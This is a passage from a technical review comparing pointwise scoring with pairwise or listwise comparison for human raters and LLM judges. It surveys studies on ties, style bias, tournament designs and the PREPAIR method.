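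A finer scale helps only if the judge uses it. In *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026), GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of 480 answers a score of exactly 0.85. Its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5's (0.39), but when it scored two answers differently, GPT-5 agreed about which was better in 73.6% of cases. Sood concludes that such a judge is more useful for comparing than for measuring. The 73.6% figure excludes ties, and it falls to about 64% if each tie counts as half right. GPT-4.1-nano scored each answer separately, so the result shows that the order of its scores is more reliable than their level. It is not evidence that seeing the answers together would help.

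The statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle also supports comparing: someone with limited information should solve the problem they have directly, without first solving a more general one. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach*, applied this to Tree of Thoughts, where the search needs to know which candidate is most promising. Scoring every candidate accurately is a harder problem. Accurate scores would identify the best candidate, but they can't be worked out just from knowing which candidate is best.

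This shows that choosing demands less than scoring, but a language model won't necessarily do better when a prompt asks it to choose. The model may in effect form two rough scores and compare them, which would make the choice no more accurate than the scores. A longer prompt may also cause errors.

### When scores carry more information

A good argument for scoring is that ten scores can be sorted to recover all 45 comparisons between ten items, and they also show how large the differences are. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, shows that processing data cannot add information to it. Scores should therefore be at least as useful as the comparisons derived from them.

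Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, pointed out that this only covers comparisons that someone computes from scores. People who compare two things directly may not be scoring them first, and may make fewer mistakes. The researchers ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, whom the researchers assigned at random either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups, with a tie as half an error. A longer version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), revised some of the results:

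| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
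| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in every task and more accurate in most of them. The advantage was largest for circles and piano notes, where people perceive a difference directly. Comparing did slightly worse on taglines, the closest match to essay plans. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" in those two rows means disagreement between workers.

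A comparison can be more accurate than a score and still be less useful, because it provides only one bit of information (first or second), while a score from 0 to 100 can provide more than six. Shah and colleagues worked out when the gain in accuracy makes up for this. Suppose the aim is to estimate the qualities of *d* items from *n* answers. With scores whose noise has a standard deviation of σ_c, the smallest worst-case squared error that any method can guarantee is

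σ_c² d / n.

If the noise in comparisons has a standard deviation of σ, the error from comparing lies between b₁σ² d / n and b₂σ² d / n, where *d* is the number of items and *n* is the number of answers. The factors b₁ and b₂ depend on the noise and on how far apart the items can be, but not on *d* or *n*. Comparing is therefore better if b₂σ² is below σ_c², where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in scores, and scoring is better if b₁σ² is above σ_c². If σ_c² falls between b₁σ² and b₂σ², the theory doesn't determine which is better. Collecting more answers or judging more items doesn't change which method is better, so the researchers suggest trying both on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

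They also combined the answers of five workers at a time to estimate actual values. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods were almost equally noisy, scores gave a slightly smaller squared error, 0.350 against 0.358. But comparisons recovered the order of the paragraphs better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 against 0.13 for scores. A system that picks one essay plan needs the order. The biggest difference in rank correlation was for city distances, 0.55 for comparisons against 0.09 for scores. That result is hard to trust because a correlation of 0.09 is close to a random order, which fits the 46% error rate for scores in the 2014 version much better than the revised rate of 20%.

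For ranking whole systems over many questions, though, scores may work better than pairwise comparisons. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) reports that average scores ranked language systems more reliably overall than Bradley–Terry fits to pairwise comparisons did. But the averages could undervalue a strong system that made rare, serious errors, and comparisons were good at finding strong systems with low average scores. Rankings from comparisons took longer to stabilize when many of the comparisons were ties.

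Rho and Lee point out that comparisons carry no information about level, which market researchers call the threshold problem. *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* (2021) gives the example of a firm that has ranked its advertising slogans by asking customers to choose among them but still doesn't know whether any are acceptable.

### Turning comparisons into a choice

A system that compares options has to decide which ones to show together and how to combine the verdicts. With eight options, the costs are as follows:

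| Method | Prompts | Options the judge reads in total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 8 | 8 | A score for each option |
| One listwise choice | 1 | 8 | A winner |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 | A winner |
| Swiss pairing, three rounds | 12 | 24 | A winner and a rough ranking |
| Round robin | 28 | 56 | A full ranking |

Showing every pair in both orders doubles the numbers for the three pairwise methods. Rotating the list, as Shi and colleagues do, turns the single listwise prompt into eight, with 64 options to read in total.

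The listwise choice requires the fewest judgments, but the judge has to consider all eight options at once. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites a recommendation from psychology to show people no more than seven. Zhang and colleagues avoid giving language models lists because prompt length is limited and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

In a knockout, the loser of each comparison drops out. Eight options need four comparisons, then two, then one. The best option has to win three times, so if it wins each comparison 76% of the time, it wins the knockout only 44% of the time. Taking the majority of five independent votes on each pair raises its chance of winning each comparison to 91% and the knockout to 75%, but takes 35 prompts instead of seven.

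Zhang and colleagues use a knockout tournament with random pairs to choose the next steps of a search, stopping when the desired number of candidates remains. Their judge compares each pair several times with differently worded prompts. In one version, the comparisons stop early if one candidate's lead is large enough, so easy pairs need fewer prompts. Candidates that lost in one round of the search can compete again in the next, against new candidates from other branches.

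A round robin compares every option with every other and chooses the one with the most wins. One unlucky comparison matters less than in a knockout. Swiss pairing, which is common in chess, is a compromise between the two. After each round, it compares options with similar records, and nobody drops out. With eight options and no ties, exactly one has three wins after three rounds. It has won as many comparisons as the winner of a knockout, so the prompts Swiss pairing adds mainly help to rank the others. Further rounds give a good option time to recover from an early loss.

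If the judge ranks the whole list instead of naming a winner, a program can combine several rankings with the Borda count. With eight options, first place gets seven points, second place six, and so on down to zero for last place, and the program adds up each option's points. This helps an option that always ranks high but seldom comes first. Suppose five rankings of three plans are A-B-C twice, C-B-A twice and B-A-C once. A and C have two first places each, and B has one. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins with six points, ahead of A with five and C with four.

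A Bradley–Terry fit can combine an incomplete set of comparisons. It finds the quality estimates that make the observed wins and losses most probable, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. After a full round robin, the fit ranks the options in the same order as a count of wins, so it is mainly useful when the options have met different opponents. An option that has won every comparison has no finite estimate, so the program has to set a limit.

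The choice of pairs also affects the accuracy of the fit. Seven comparisons can connect eight options in a chain (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on) or in a star, with one option compared with each of the others. Any two options in the star are at most two comparisons apart, while the ends of the chain are seven apart, and the errors add up along the way. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves that, for a large number of comparisons *n*, the worst-case squared error for *d* options grows like d²/n for a star and at least as fast as d³/n for a chain. Two groups of options joined by a single link have the same weakness as the chain.

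### When people change their minds

Seeing options together can change which qualities people focus on, as well as how accurately they judge them. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one, a statistically weak difference (p = 0.1). Students who saw both offered clearly more for the torn one.

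Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore base their price on its cover. When they see both dictionaries, they can easily judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

Hsee tested this with two imaginary job candidates who would program in a language called KY. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs; the other had a 3.0 and had written 70. Students confirmed that they understood the grades much better than the numbers of programs. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that when each student saw only one candidate, the average salary offer was $32,700 for the one with better grades and $26,800 for the one with more experience. When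 students saw both, the average offers were $31,200 and $33,200, so the more experienced candidate received the higher offer.

In both experiments, everyone answered with an amount of money, and only the number of options in view changed. This is the mixed case that Whitehouse and colleagues tried with model judges. The reversals therefore came from seeing the other option, not from choosing instead of scoring. An earlier experiment in the same review changed both the number of options in view and the type of answer. People considered offers for splitting a sum of money with a neighbour. When they saw two offers together, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they rated the offers one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating.

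A reversal doesn't show which judgement is better, but sometimes the answer is obvious. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as good, since the buyer can throw the broken pieces away, and people who saw both sets preferred it.

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either way of judging is reliable. A judge who sees one option alone can miss an important quality, and one who sees two together can focus on a difference that hardly matters. If one essay is 900 words and the other 1,100, a judge who sees both may treat the extra length as a merit, even though the reader, who will receive only one of them, might never notice it.

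Hsee and colleagues argue that people can also judge a test score without comparing it to another if they know the average, or the best and worst possible results. A score of 610 means little to someone who has never heard of the test, but it is clearly good to someone who knows that scores run from 550 to 650 and average 590. A rating prompt could provide similar help by including examples of a weak plan and a strong one. This would give some of the benefit of comparing while still producing scores that show how good each plan is.

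### Ratings that change from day to day

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Paid American participants recruited online judged how positive or negative each term was. In the rating version, twenty people gave each term a number from −4 to 4. In the best-worst version, people saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two picks determine the order within five of the six possible pairs. A term's score was the percentage of times people picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

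To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split each method's answers into two halves, scored each half, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. With about 32,000 answers per half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference is small, but best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. It helped most with difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

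The experiment also provides evidence that people's standards drift. People rated 180 of the terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart, and gave a different number 37% of the time. When the number changed, it moved by 1.27 points on average. Changes were more common after longer gaps, as one would expect if standards drift.

The comparison isn't quite even, because a best-worst answer involves reading four terms and making two picks, while a rating involves reading one term and giving one number. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted each as one annotation and didn't measure the effort. High reliability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both halves of the answers could share the same mistake. Using all the answers, the two methods produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.93.

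### Exams and translations

Schools and exam boards have tried comparing pupils' work instead of marking it. Teachers choose the better piece in each of many pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices places the pieces on a scale. Cambridge switched from ranking to numerical marks in 1792 because student numbers were growing. Before then, examiners reviewed all the papers on the last evening of the exams and published a ranking by midnight.

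Early trials of comparative judgement reported reliability figures above 0.9, which is very high for essays. The figure estimates how much of the spread in the final scores reflects real differences between the pieces of work rather than error. Many of these trials used adaptive pairing, where a program keeps matching pieces with similar provisional scores. In 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, showed with simulations that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure and can produce a high one even when the verdicts are random.

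This happens because early lucky results affect which essays are compared next. Suppose judges toss a coin for every pair. An essay that wins its first comparison then meets other winners, and if it wins again, it scores higher than essays that were already rated above average. It seldom meets the essays at the bottom, which would beat it half the time and reveal the error. The scores spread out, and the formula counts this spread as real differences in quality. A safer check is to have two separate groups of judges compare the same work and see whether their scales agree. The same caution applies to any system that reports how well a Swiss tournament has separated a language model's outputs.

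Machine translation evaluation moved from comparing to scoring. At WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, people used to rank five translations of a sentence at a time, and the organisers turned each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons. In 2017 the competition switched to direct assessment, in which people rate one translation at a time from 0 to 100. People had often disagreed about the rankings, and the two methods had ordered the systems similarly in a 2016 trial.

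Direct assessment makes up for much of what separate scoring loses in two ways. The organisers adjust each person's scores to the same average and spread, which removes consistent harshness, the constant offset that cancels in the derivation above. The adjustment can't remove drift within one person's scores. The organisers also average many ratings per system, so random errors tend to cancel. A model picking one of five essay plans has far fewer ratings to average, so the success of direct assessment is weak evidence that scoring works well for that choice.

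### Ratings and rankings of model outputs

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal et al., 2024) collected 1-to-7 ratings of answers written by language models, and direct choices between two answers, from people and AI judges. The preference implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct choice about 60% of the time, for both people and AI judges. Part of this disagreement may come from equal ratings, which imply no preference.

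For some pairs, people gave higher ratings to answers dense with information but preferred the more accurate answer when choosing between the two. Hsee's hypothesis would explain this, because a reader can easily see that an answer is full of information but may not suspect an error until another answer contradicts it. If so, the choice is probably the better judgement, though the disagreement alone doesn't prove either method right.

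The method of judging also affected which model did better. *Peering Through Preferences* tested models that used either choices between answers or ratings of single answers to pick their outputs or learn from feedback. Judges preferred the choice-based models when they compared the models' answers with a reference answer, but not when they rated the answers separately. A system that selects outputs by comparison should therefore not be tested only by comparison, because the test may reward the same features as the selection.

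### From people to model judges

The formulas apply to any judge, human or not, whose choices follow a consistent order with some random error. The arithmetic of tournaments and the threshold problem also apply to nonhuman judges.

The case for a drifting standard is weaker. People get tired, and their moods and standards change over hours or days. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change in these ways between prompts. If it always picks the most probable word, the same rating prompt should give the same score each time, apart from small variations in the computation. Its standard can still vary if it picks words at random or the wording of the prompt changes. Each option may also lead it to apply the criteria differently. But these variations could be much smaller than the drift in the example, and then judging the options together would add little.

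Hsee's explanation may apply more strongly to models than to people. Someone who marks thirty essays remembers the earlier ones, and Hsee and colleagues note that this makes the later judgements partly comparative. A model that gets each essay in a fresh prompt has no memory of the others. Its training has given it a general idea of what essays are like, but it doesn't know how good the other four plans for this essay are.

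The time people saved by comparing in Shah and colleagues' experiments doesn't carry over directly to model judges, because the cost of running a model judge depends mostly on how much text it reads and writes. In a round robin of eight long answers, the judge reads each one seven times. The limit of seven options comes from studies of human memory, and a model's limit may be higher or lower.

A developer can measure the drift by having the judge score the same plan many times, with small changes to the wording of the instructions. If the scores hardly vary, a shared standard helps little, and any advantage of comparing must come from fewer ties or from what the judge learns by seeing the other plans.

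## Agreement with human labels on ordinary and on misleading outputs

Researchers can test a model judge directly by giving it outputs that people have already ranked or scored. The judge scores each output on its own in one run and compares the outputs in another, and the researchers count how often each method agrees with the human labels. Strong judges usually agree with people more often when they compare, at least on ordinary outputs. When the worse output looks better on the surface, scoring often agrees with people as much as comparing does, or more.

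### Counting agreement

When people label pairs of outputs, agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the output that people preferred. Random guessing gets half the pairs right, or a third if ties are allowed. When there are many outputs per prompt, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation instead. It is 1 if the judge and the people put the outputs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

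How ties are counted can change the agreement rate a lot. In *MindTailor* (2026), which compares chatbots for emotional support, two model judges gave the same verdict 66% of the time when a tie counted as a verdict, and 82% of the time when the researchers dropped every comparison that either judge called a tie. The paper also cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that people agreed with each other about 63% of the time with ties and 81% without. A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time could therefore be above or below the human level, depending on whether ties are counted.

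Pooled labels can also make a judge look better than it is. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained people had rated for fluency. Two raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.39, but one rater's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average of all the raters, because individual errors cancel in the average. A model that reaches 0.62 against the average is therefore only as good as one typical rater, though it looks much better when compared with 0.39. For a fairer comparison, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) proposes either measuring people against pooled labels too or treating the model as one more rater.

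Both methods are tested against the same labels, so these problems mostly affect how good a judge seems overall. But the way people produced the labels could favour one method. The people who labelled MT-bench chose between two answers, and people who see two answers together may weigh their qualities differently from people who see only one. A judge that compares answers may match such labels partly because it also saw two answers together.

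### The early case for comparing

*LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) tested small open models on several kinds of short text. One dataset, SummEval, has 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 passages, with human scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The models scored each summary from 1 to 10. They also compared every pair of summaries of the same passage in both orders, which took 240 comparisons per passage. The researchers then ranked the summaries by their share of wins.

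Comparing outputs matched human judgments much better than scoring them did. On coherence, a version of Google's FlanT5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) had a correlation with human judgments of 0.51 when it compared and 0.15 when it scored. Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters had correlations of 0.41 and 0.10. FlanT5's comparisons also matched human judgments better than scores from ChatGPT, a far larger model, which had a correlation of 0.45.

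The large number of comparisons was not the main reason. FlanT5 ordered 68.0% of summary pairs correctly when Liusie and colleagues used only the two comparisons between the summaries in each pair, and 70.9% when they used all 240.

The scoring method was weak, however, because the researchers sampled one number from the model at random, so the same summary could easily get a 5 or a 7. They also tried G-Eval, which uses a more detailed prompt and averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the larger Llama 2 model's agreement with human labels on coherence from 0.10 to 0.53, above the 0.41 it reached by comparing summaries. For the smaller Llama 2 model, the averaged scores beat the comparisons on three of the four qualities. FlanT5 with 3 billion parameters still did better on all four by comparing.

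Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, asked whether a model's scores disagree with people's only because the model uses the scale differently. For example, it might rarely give a score below 3. They corrected for this by reweighting the probability of each score *s* for a text *y*:

corrected p(s | y) ∝ p(s | y) × p_human(s) / p_judge(s).

The last two terms are how often people and the judge give that score overall. If people give a 2 twice as often as the judge does, the correction doubles the weight of a 2. Applying it reduced the judge's average error from 1.62 points to 1.16 on a set of stories, but increased it from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. The paper concludes that the model and the people have different ideas of what a text with a given score looks like. The experiment measured how far off the judge's scores were, so it doesn't show that the judge would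 have chosen the wrong text.

The models then compared texts, using a sorting procedure that avoids comparing every pair. GPT-4-turbo's correlation with people rose from 0.44 to 0.53 for the coherence of summaries and from 0.35 to 0.44 for the coherence of stories. For the consistency of summaries, GPT-4-turbo's correlation hardly changed and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 0.49 to 0.45. People had given 87% of the summaries the top score for consistency, so there were few differences to detect.

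### The model matters more than the prompt

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 open models with 15 prompting methods on four sets of human-labelled pairs of outputs. All 15 methods end with a choice between two outputs, so the study doesn't compare scoring with choosing. Accuracy varied more with the model than with the prompting method. With a simple prompt, it ranged from about 50% for the weakest models, no better than guessing, to 84.5% for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The averages for the 15 prompting methods ranged only from 60.8% to 67.9%.

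In one method, which resembles the vote in Tree of Thoughts, the judge compared the same two outputs nine times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the majority decided. The majority was right 66.2% of the time on average, compared with 65.6% for a single comparison with reasoning and 66.2% for a single comparison without it. We would expect such a small gain if the nine votes mostly shared their errors. A vote among five different prompting methods did slightly better, at 67.3%, but the best of the five scored 67.6% on its own.

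### Getting more information out of a score

Wang and colleagues, whose method of averaging scores appeared earlier, compared scoring and choosing directly. Their main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with the better one labeled. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its single most probable scores agreed with the labels 84.0% of the time, compared with 89.7% when it chose between the answers. Averaging over its probabilities raised these figures to 88.0% and 90.5%, which narrowed the gap from 5.7 percentage points to 2.5.

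Averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, helps because two answers can have the same most probable score but differ in the other probabilities. In one illustration, the most probable score for each of two stories is 5 out of 5, but the averages are 3.84 and 3.31. The judge assigns a higher probability to a low score for the second story, and using only the most probable score would discard that difference.

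The number of ties explains almost all of the gain. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs. A tie counts as half right, and on those pairs the averages picked the better answer 72% of the time. Breaking the ties should therefore add

0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

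A finer scale alone doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o could use any whole number from 1 to 99, its most probable scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. It probably used a few numbers repeatedly, like the model in Sood's experiment that gave most answers 0.85.

Written reasoning can also remove useful information from a judge's scores. Once a judge has written that an answer is good but too short, for example, it tends to put nearly all the probability on one score. Reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half. On RewardBench, averaged scores from the small Llama model were right 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

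Wang and colleagues also tested the mixed case, in which the judge sees both answers and scores each one. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the judge writes no reasoning and its probabilities are averaged. Chat Hard is a part of RewardBench that includes many misleading pairs.

| Judge and test | Scores, one answer in view | Scores, both in view | Choice, both in view |
|---|---|---|---|
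| GPT-4o, all of RewardBench | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o, MT-bench | 83.2 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 79.8 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all of RewardBench | 79.3 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-bench | 81.5 | 81.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chat Hard | 58.8 | 45.0 | 44.1 |

Which part of a comparison helped GPT-4o depended on the benchmark. On RewardBench as a whole, it did better when choosing instead of scoring, but seeing the other answer didn't help. On MT-bench, it gained from seeing the other answer and not from choosing.

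The small Llama model did best on all three tests when it scored answers separately. Reasoning before choosing between answers raised its RewardBench result from 68.6% to 74.2%, still below its result with separate scoring. Wang and colleagues recommend comparison for large judges and separate scoring for small ones. They suggest that a small model can't make good use of the longer prompt that comparison requires.

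This seems to contradict Liusie and colleagues, whose small models gained a lot from comparing. Part of the difference comes from how the scores were read, since averaging removed much or all of the gap for their Llama 2 models. The task may matter too. Uehara cites a 2025 experiment by Shibata and Miyamura in which the same small Llama 3.1 model marked essays. Its agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.633 when it compared essays and 0.021 when it scored them in the ordinary way. This measure also penalises marks that are in the right order but at the wrong level.

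GPT-4o ranked six answers to each MT-bench question in a single prompt, and its order matched the human label for 86.8% of the labelled pairs. This is the most relevant result for choosing among five essay plans. Ranking the list was slightly better than comparing two answers at a time (85.9%) and clearly better than scoring (83.2%). Agreement fell to 83.7% when GPT-4o had to write down its preference for every pair before ranking the list.

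### Answers that look better than they are

An ordinary test pair contains two honest attempts at the same task. The better answer is often also better written, so a judge can get many pairs right by looking at style. LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs, separates quality from style by pairing an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks impressive but doesn't. For instance, the instruction may ask for one example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other gives a polished survey of self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and fraud detection.

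Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, ran judges both ways on these pairs and on 1,131 human verdicts from MT-bench. The percentages show agreement with the human labels:

| Judge | MT-bench, scoring | MT-bench, comparing | LLMBar, scoring | LLMBar, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.5 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
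| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

All four judges in the table did better by comparing on MT-bench and by scoring on LLMBar. On LLMBar, GPT-4o's lead for scoring is only six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's is 52. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than random guessing when it compared LLMBar answers, so it was favoring the misleading ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't in the table, did better by scoring on both tests.

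The MT-bench figures look low partly because ties were allowed, and people agree on only about 63% of MT-bench pairs when ties count. On LLMBar, where the better answer is clearer, Liu, Shi and colleagues report that people agree on 95% of pairs.

A difference in method could have produced this reversal. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores on MT-bench and probability-weighted scores on LLMBar. Whole-number scores often tie, which put scoring at a disadvantage on MT-bench but not on LLMBar. To check this, they tested 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, using weighted scores and no ties. Comparing still did better than scoring for all four judges, by 93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o and by 88.0% to 75.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reversal is therefore probably real, but the 17-point gap for GPT-4o on MT-bench exaggerates the advantage of comparing, since the gap was less than 4 points with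 weighted scores on the RewardBench pairs.

Comparing can make a bias more harmful without making it larger, because it reduces random error and so makes the judge more consistent, even when the judge is wrong. In the example from measurement theory, the random part of the difference between two options had a standard deviation of 1.58 when the judge scored them separately and 0.71 when it compared them. Suppose the judge overrates a misleading answer because it sounds confident, putting it 0.3 points ahead of the better answer on average. The judge will then pick the wrong answer 58% of the time by scoring and 66% of the time by comparing.

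Comparing outputs probably does more than reduce random error. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 61% of the LLMBar pairs when it scored each output and on 49% when it compared the two. If comparing only reduced random error, a judge that was usually right when scoring should normally have been right more often when comparing.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge comparing two answers focuses on differences that are easy to see, as an interviewer might prefer the more fluent of two candidates for a technical job. To examine this, they asked the judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose but had given the problem too little weight.

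That figure may be slightly too high, because a judge that has to list weaknesses will list several, and one may be right by luck. The researchers also did the checking themselves. But the accuracy results support their interpretation. Asking for an explanation before the choice lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 85.9% to 83.1% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 63.0%, so analyzing the two answers together in more detail didn't improve the models' choices.

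### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added misleading features to answers by having a model rewrite them to sound more assertive, to use longer and more complex language, or to flatter the user. They instructed the model to keep every fact and number, including the wrong ones. For example, "There were 15 people who got on the bus" became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus". The judges were one small and one large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families.

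On MT-bench, each judge first gave its preference between two original answers. The researchers then rewrote the rejected answer and repeated the judgement, counting a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. Averaged over the four judges, each kind of rewriting flipped about 35% of preferences when the judges compared answers and 9% to 10% when they scored each one. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

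These two rates are not fully comparable, because ties make flips harder under scoring. If two answers have whole-number scores of 5 and 6, the lower-scoring one must gain two points after rewriting to win, because gaining one only makes a tie. In a comparison, a slight change of preference is enough. Pairs that tie from the start also have no rejected answer to rewrite. Tripathi and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties in this test. If half the pairs had tied at first and counted as not flipped, a rate of 9% would mean that 18% of the actual preferences had flipped.

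In the researchers' other test, both answers in each pair followed the same formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was the right verdict. When the judges scored the answers, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but when they compared them, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%. The scores were averages over the judge's probabilities. Such averages are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded them, which would hide any bias too small to move a score to the next whole number.

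The 35% may also include flips that the added feature didn't cause. A recent model, o3-mini, rewrote answers from much older models such as LLaMA-13B, and may have made them clearer as well as more assertive. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how often preferences flip without the added feature.

A further experiment avoids these problems because a program could check which answer was better. One answer followed three formatting instructions, and the other broke one, two or all three. The prompt told the judges to consider only these instructions and to ignore length. Without any restyling, the two large judges usually identified the better answer with either method. Making the worse answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed the accuracy of the scores. These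 results are stronger evidence than the flip rates that style misleads these judges more when they compare answers than when they score them. People showed the opposite pattern in *Peering Through Preferences*, where their ratings, rather than their comparisons, favoured dense answers over accurate ones.

Style matters most when a developer has a reason to exploit it. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked chatbots in a comparison-based ranking and made their answers more assertive. The chatbots rose sharply in that ranking without giving better information, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

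How much style bias harms a single choice depends on how much the options differ in quality. Picking the more confident of two equally good essay plans does no harm, but confidence can outweigh a real difference in quality, as it did in the formatting experiment.

### Assessing separately before choosing

If the trouble comes from analysing two answers together, the judge could analyse each one alone before comparing them. Jeong and colleagues call this method PREPAIR. The judge writes an assessment of each answer in a separate prompt, then chooses between the answers in a third prompt that contains both answers and both assessments.

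On LLMBar, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 48.6% to 70.8%, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 improved less, from 77.7% to 80.9%, and GPT-4o got only one more pair right. On MT-bench, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well as before, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 lost about three points each.

To test whether separation was the reason, the researchers also had the judge write the two assessments while seeing both answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo then reached only 37.6% and GPT-4o mini 68.7%, hardly better than with an ordinary comparison. Llama improved about half as much as it did with separate prompts. Most of the weaker judges' improvement therefore came from separating the prompts. GPT-4o was equally accurate with both versions.

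Liu, Shi and colleagues independently tested PREPAIR and 14 other methods on 25 open models. PREPAIR had the highest average accuracy, at 67.9% against 66.2% for a simple comparison. Nearly all of the gain came from LLMBar's misleading pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. Accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8% on summaries written to detailed instructions. When each method was paired with the model that suited it best, PREPAIR ranked seventh. Strong models did better with a method that had them first write down what a good answer would need and draft one themselves.

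PREPAIR takes three prompts to compare a pair instead of one, but a system can reuse the assessments. Five essay plans would need five assessments, which could then go into every comparison or into one prompt that holds all five plans. Jeong and colleagues tested PREPAIR only on pairs, so whether it would improve a vote on a list is unknown.

### Newer judges

The judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much stronger. The problem shrank as the GPT models improved, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. Models that reason at length before answering may be misled even less often. In tests by Liu, Shi and colleagues, o1-mini, an early model of this kind, was right on 88.6% of the LLMBar pairs with a simple comparison, the best result of any model tested. But LLMBar's misleading answers are as old as those judges, and newer models can write more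 persuasive ones.

On ordinary outputs, comparing still had an advantage over scoring in 2026. Landesberg found that, on 7,000 pairs, comparing agreed with the reference labels 81.1% of the time and scoring 75.2%. Scoring also produced far more ties.

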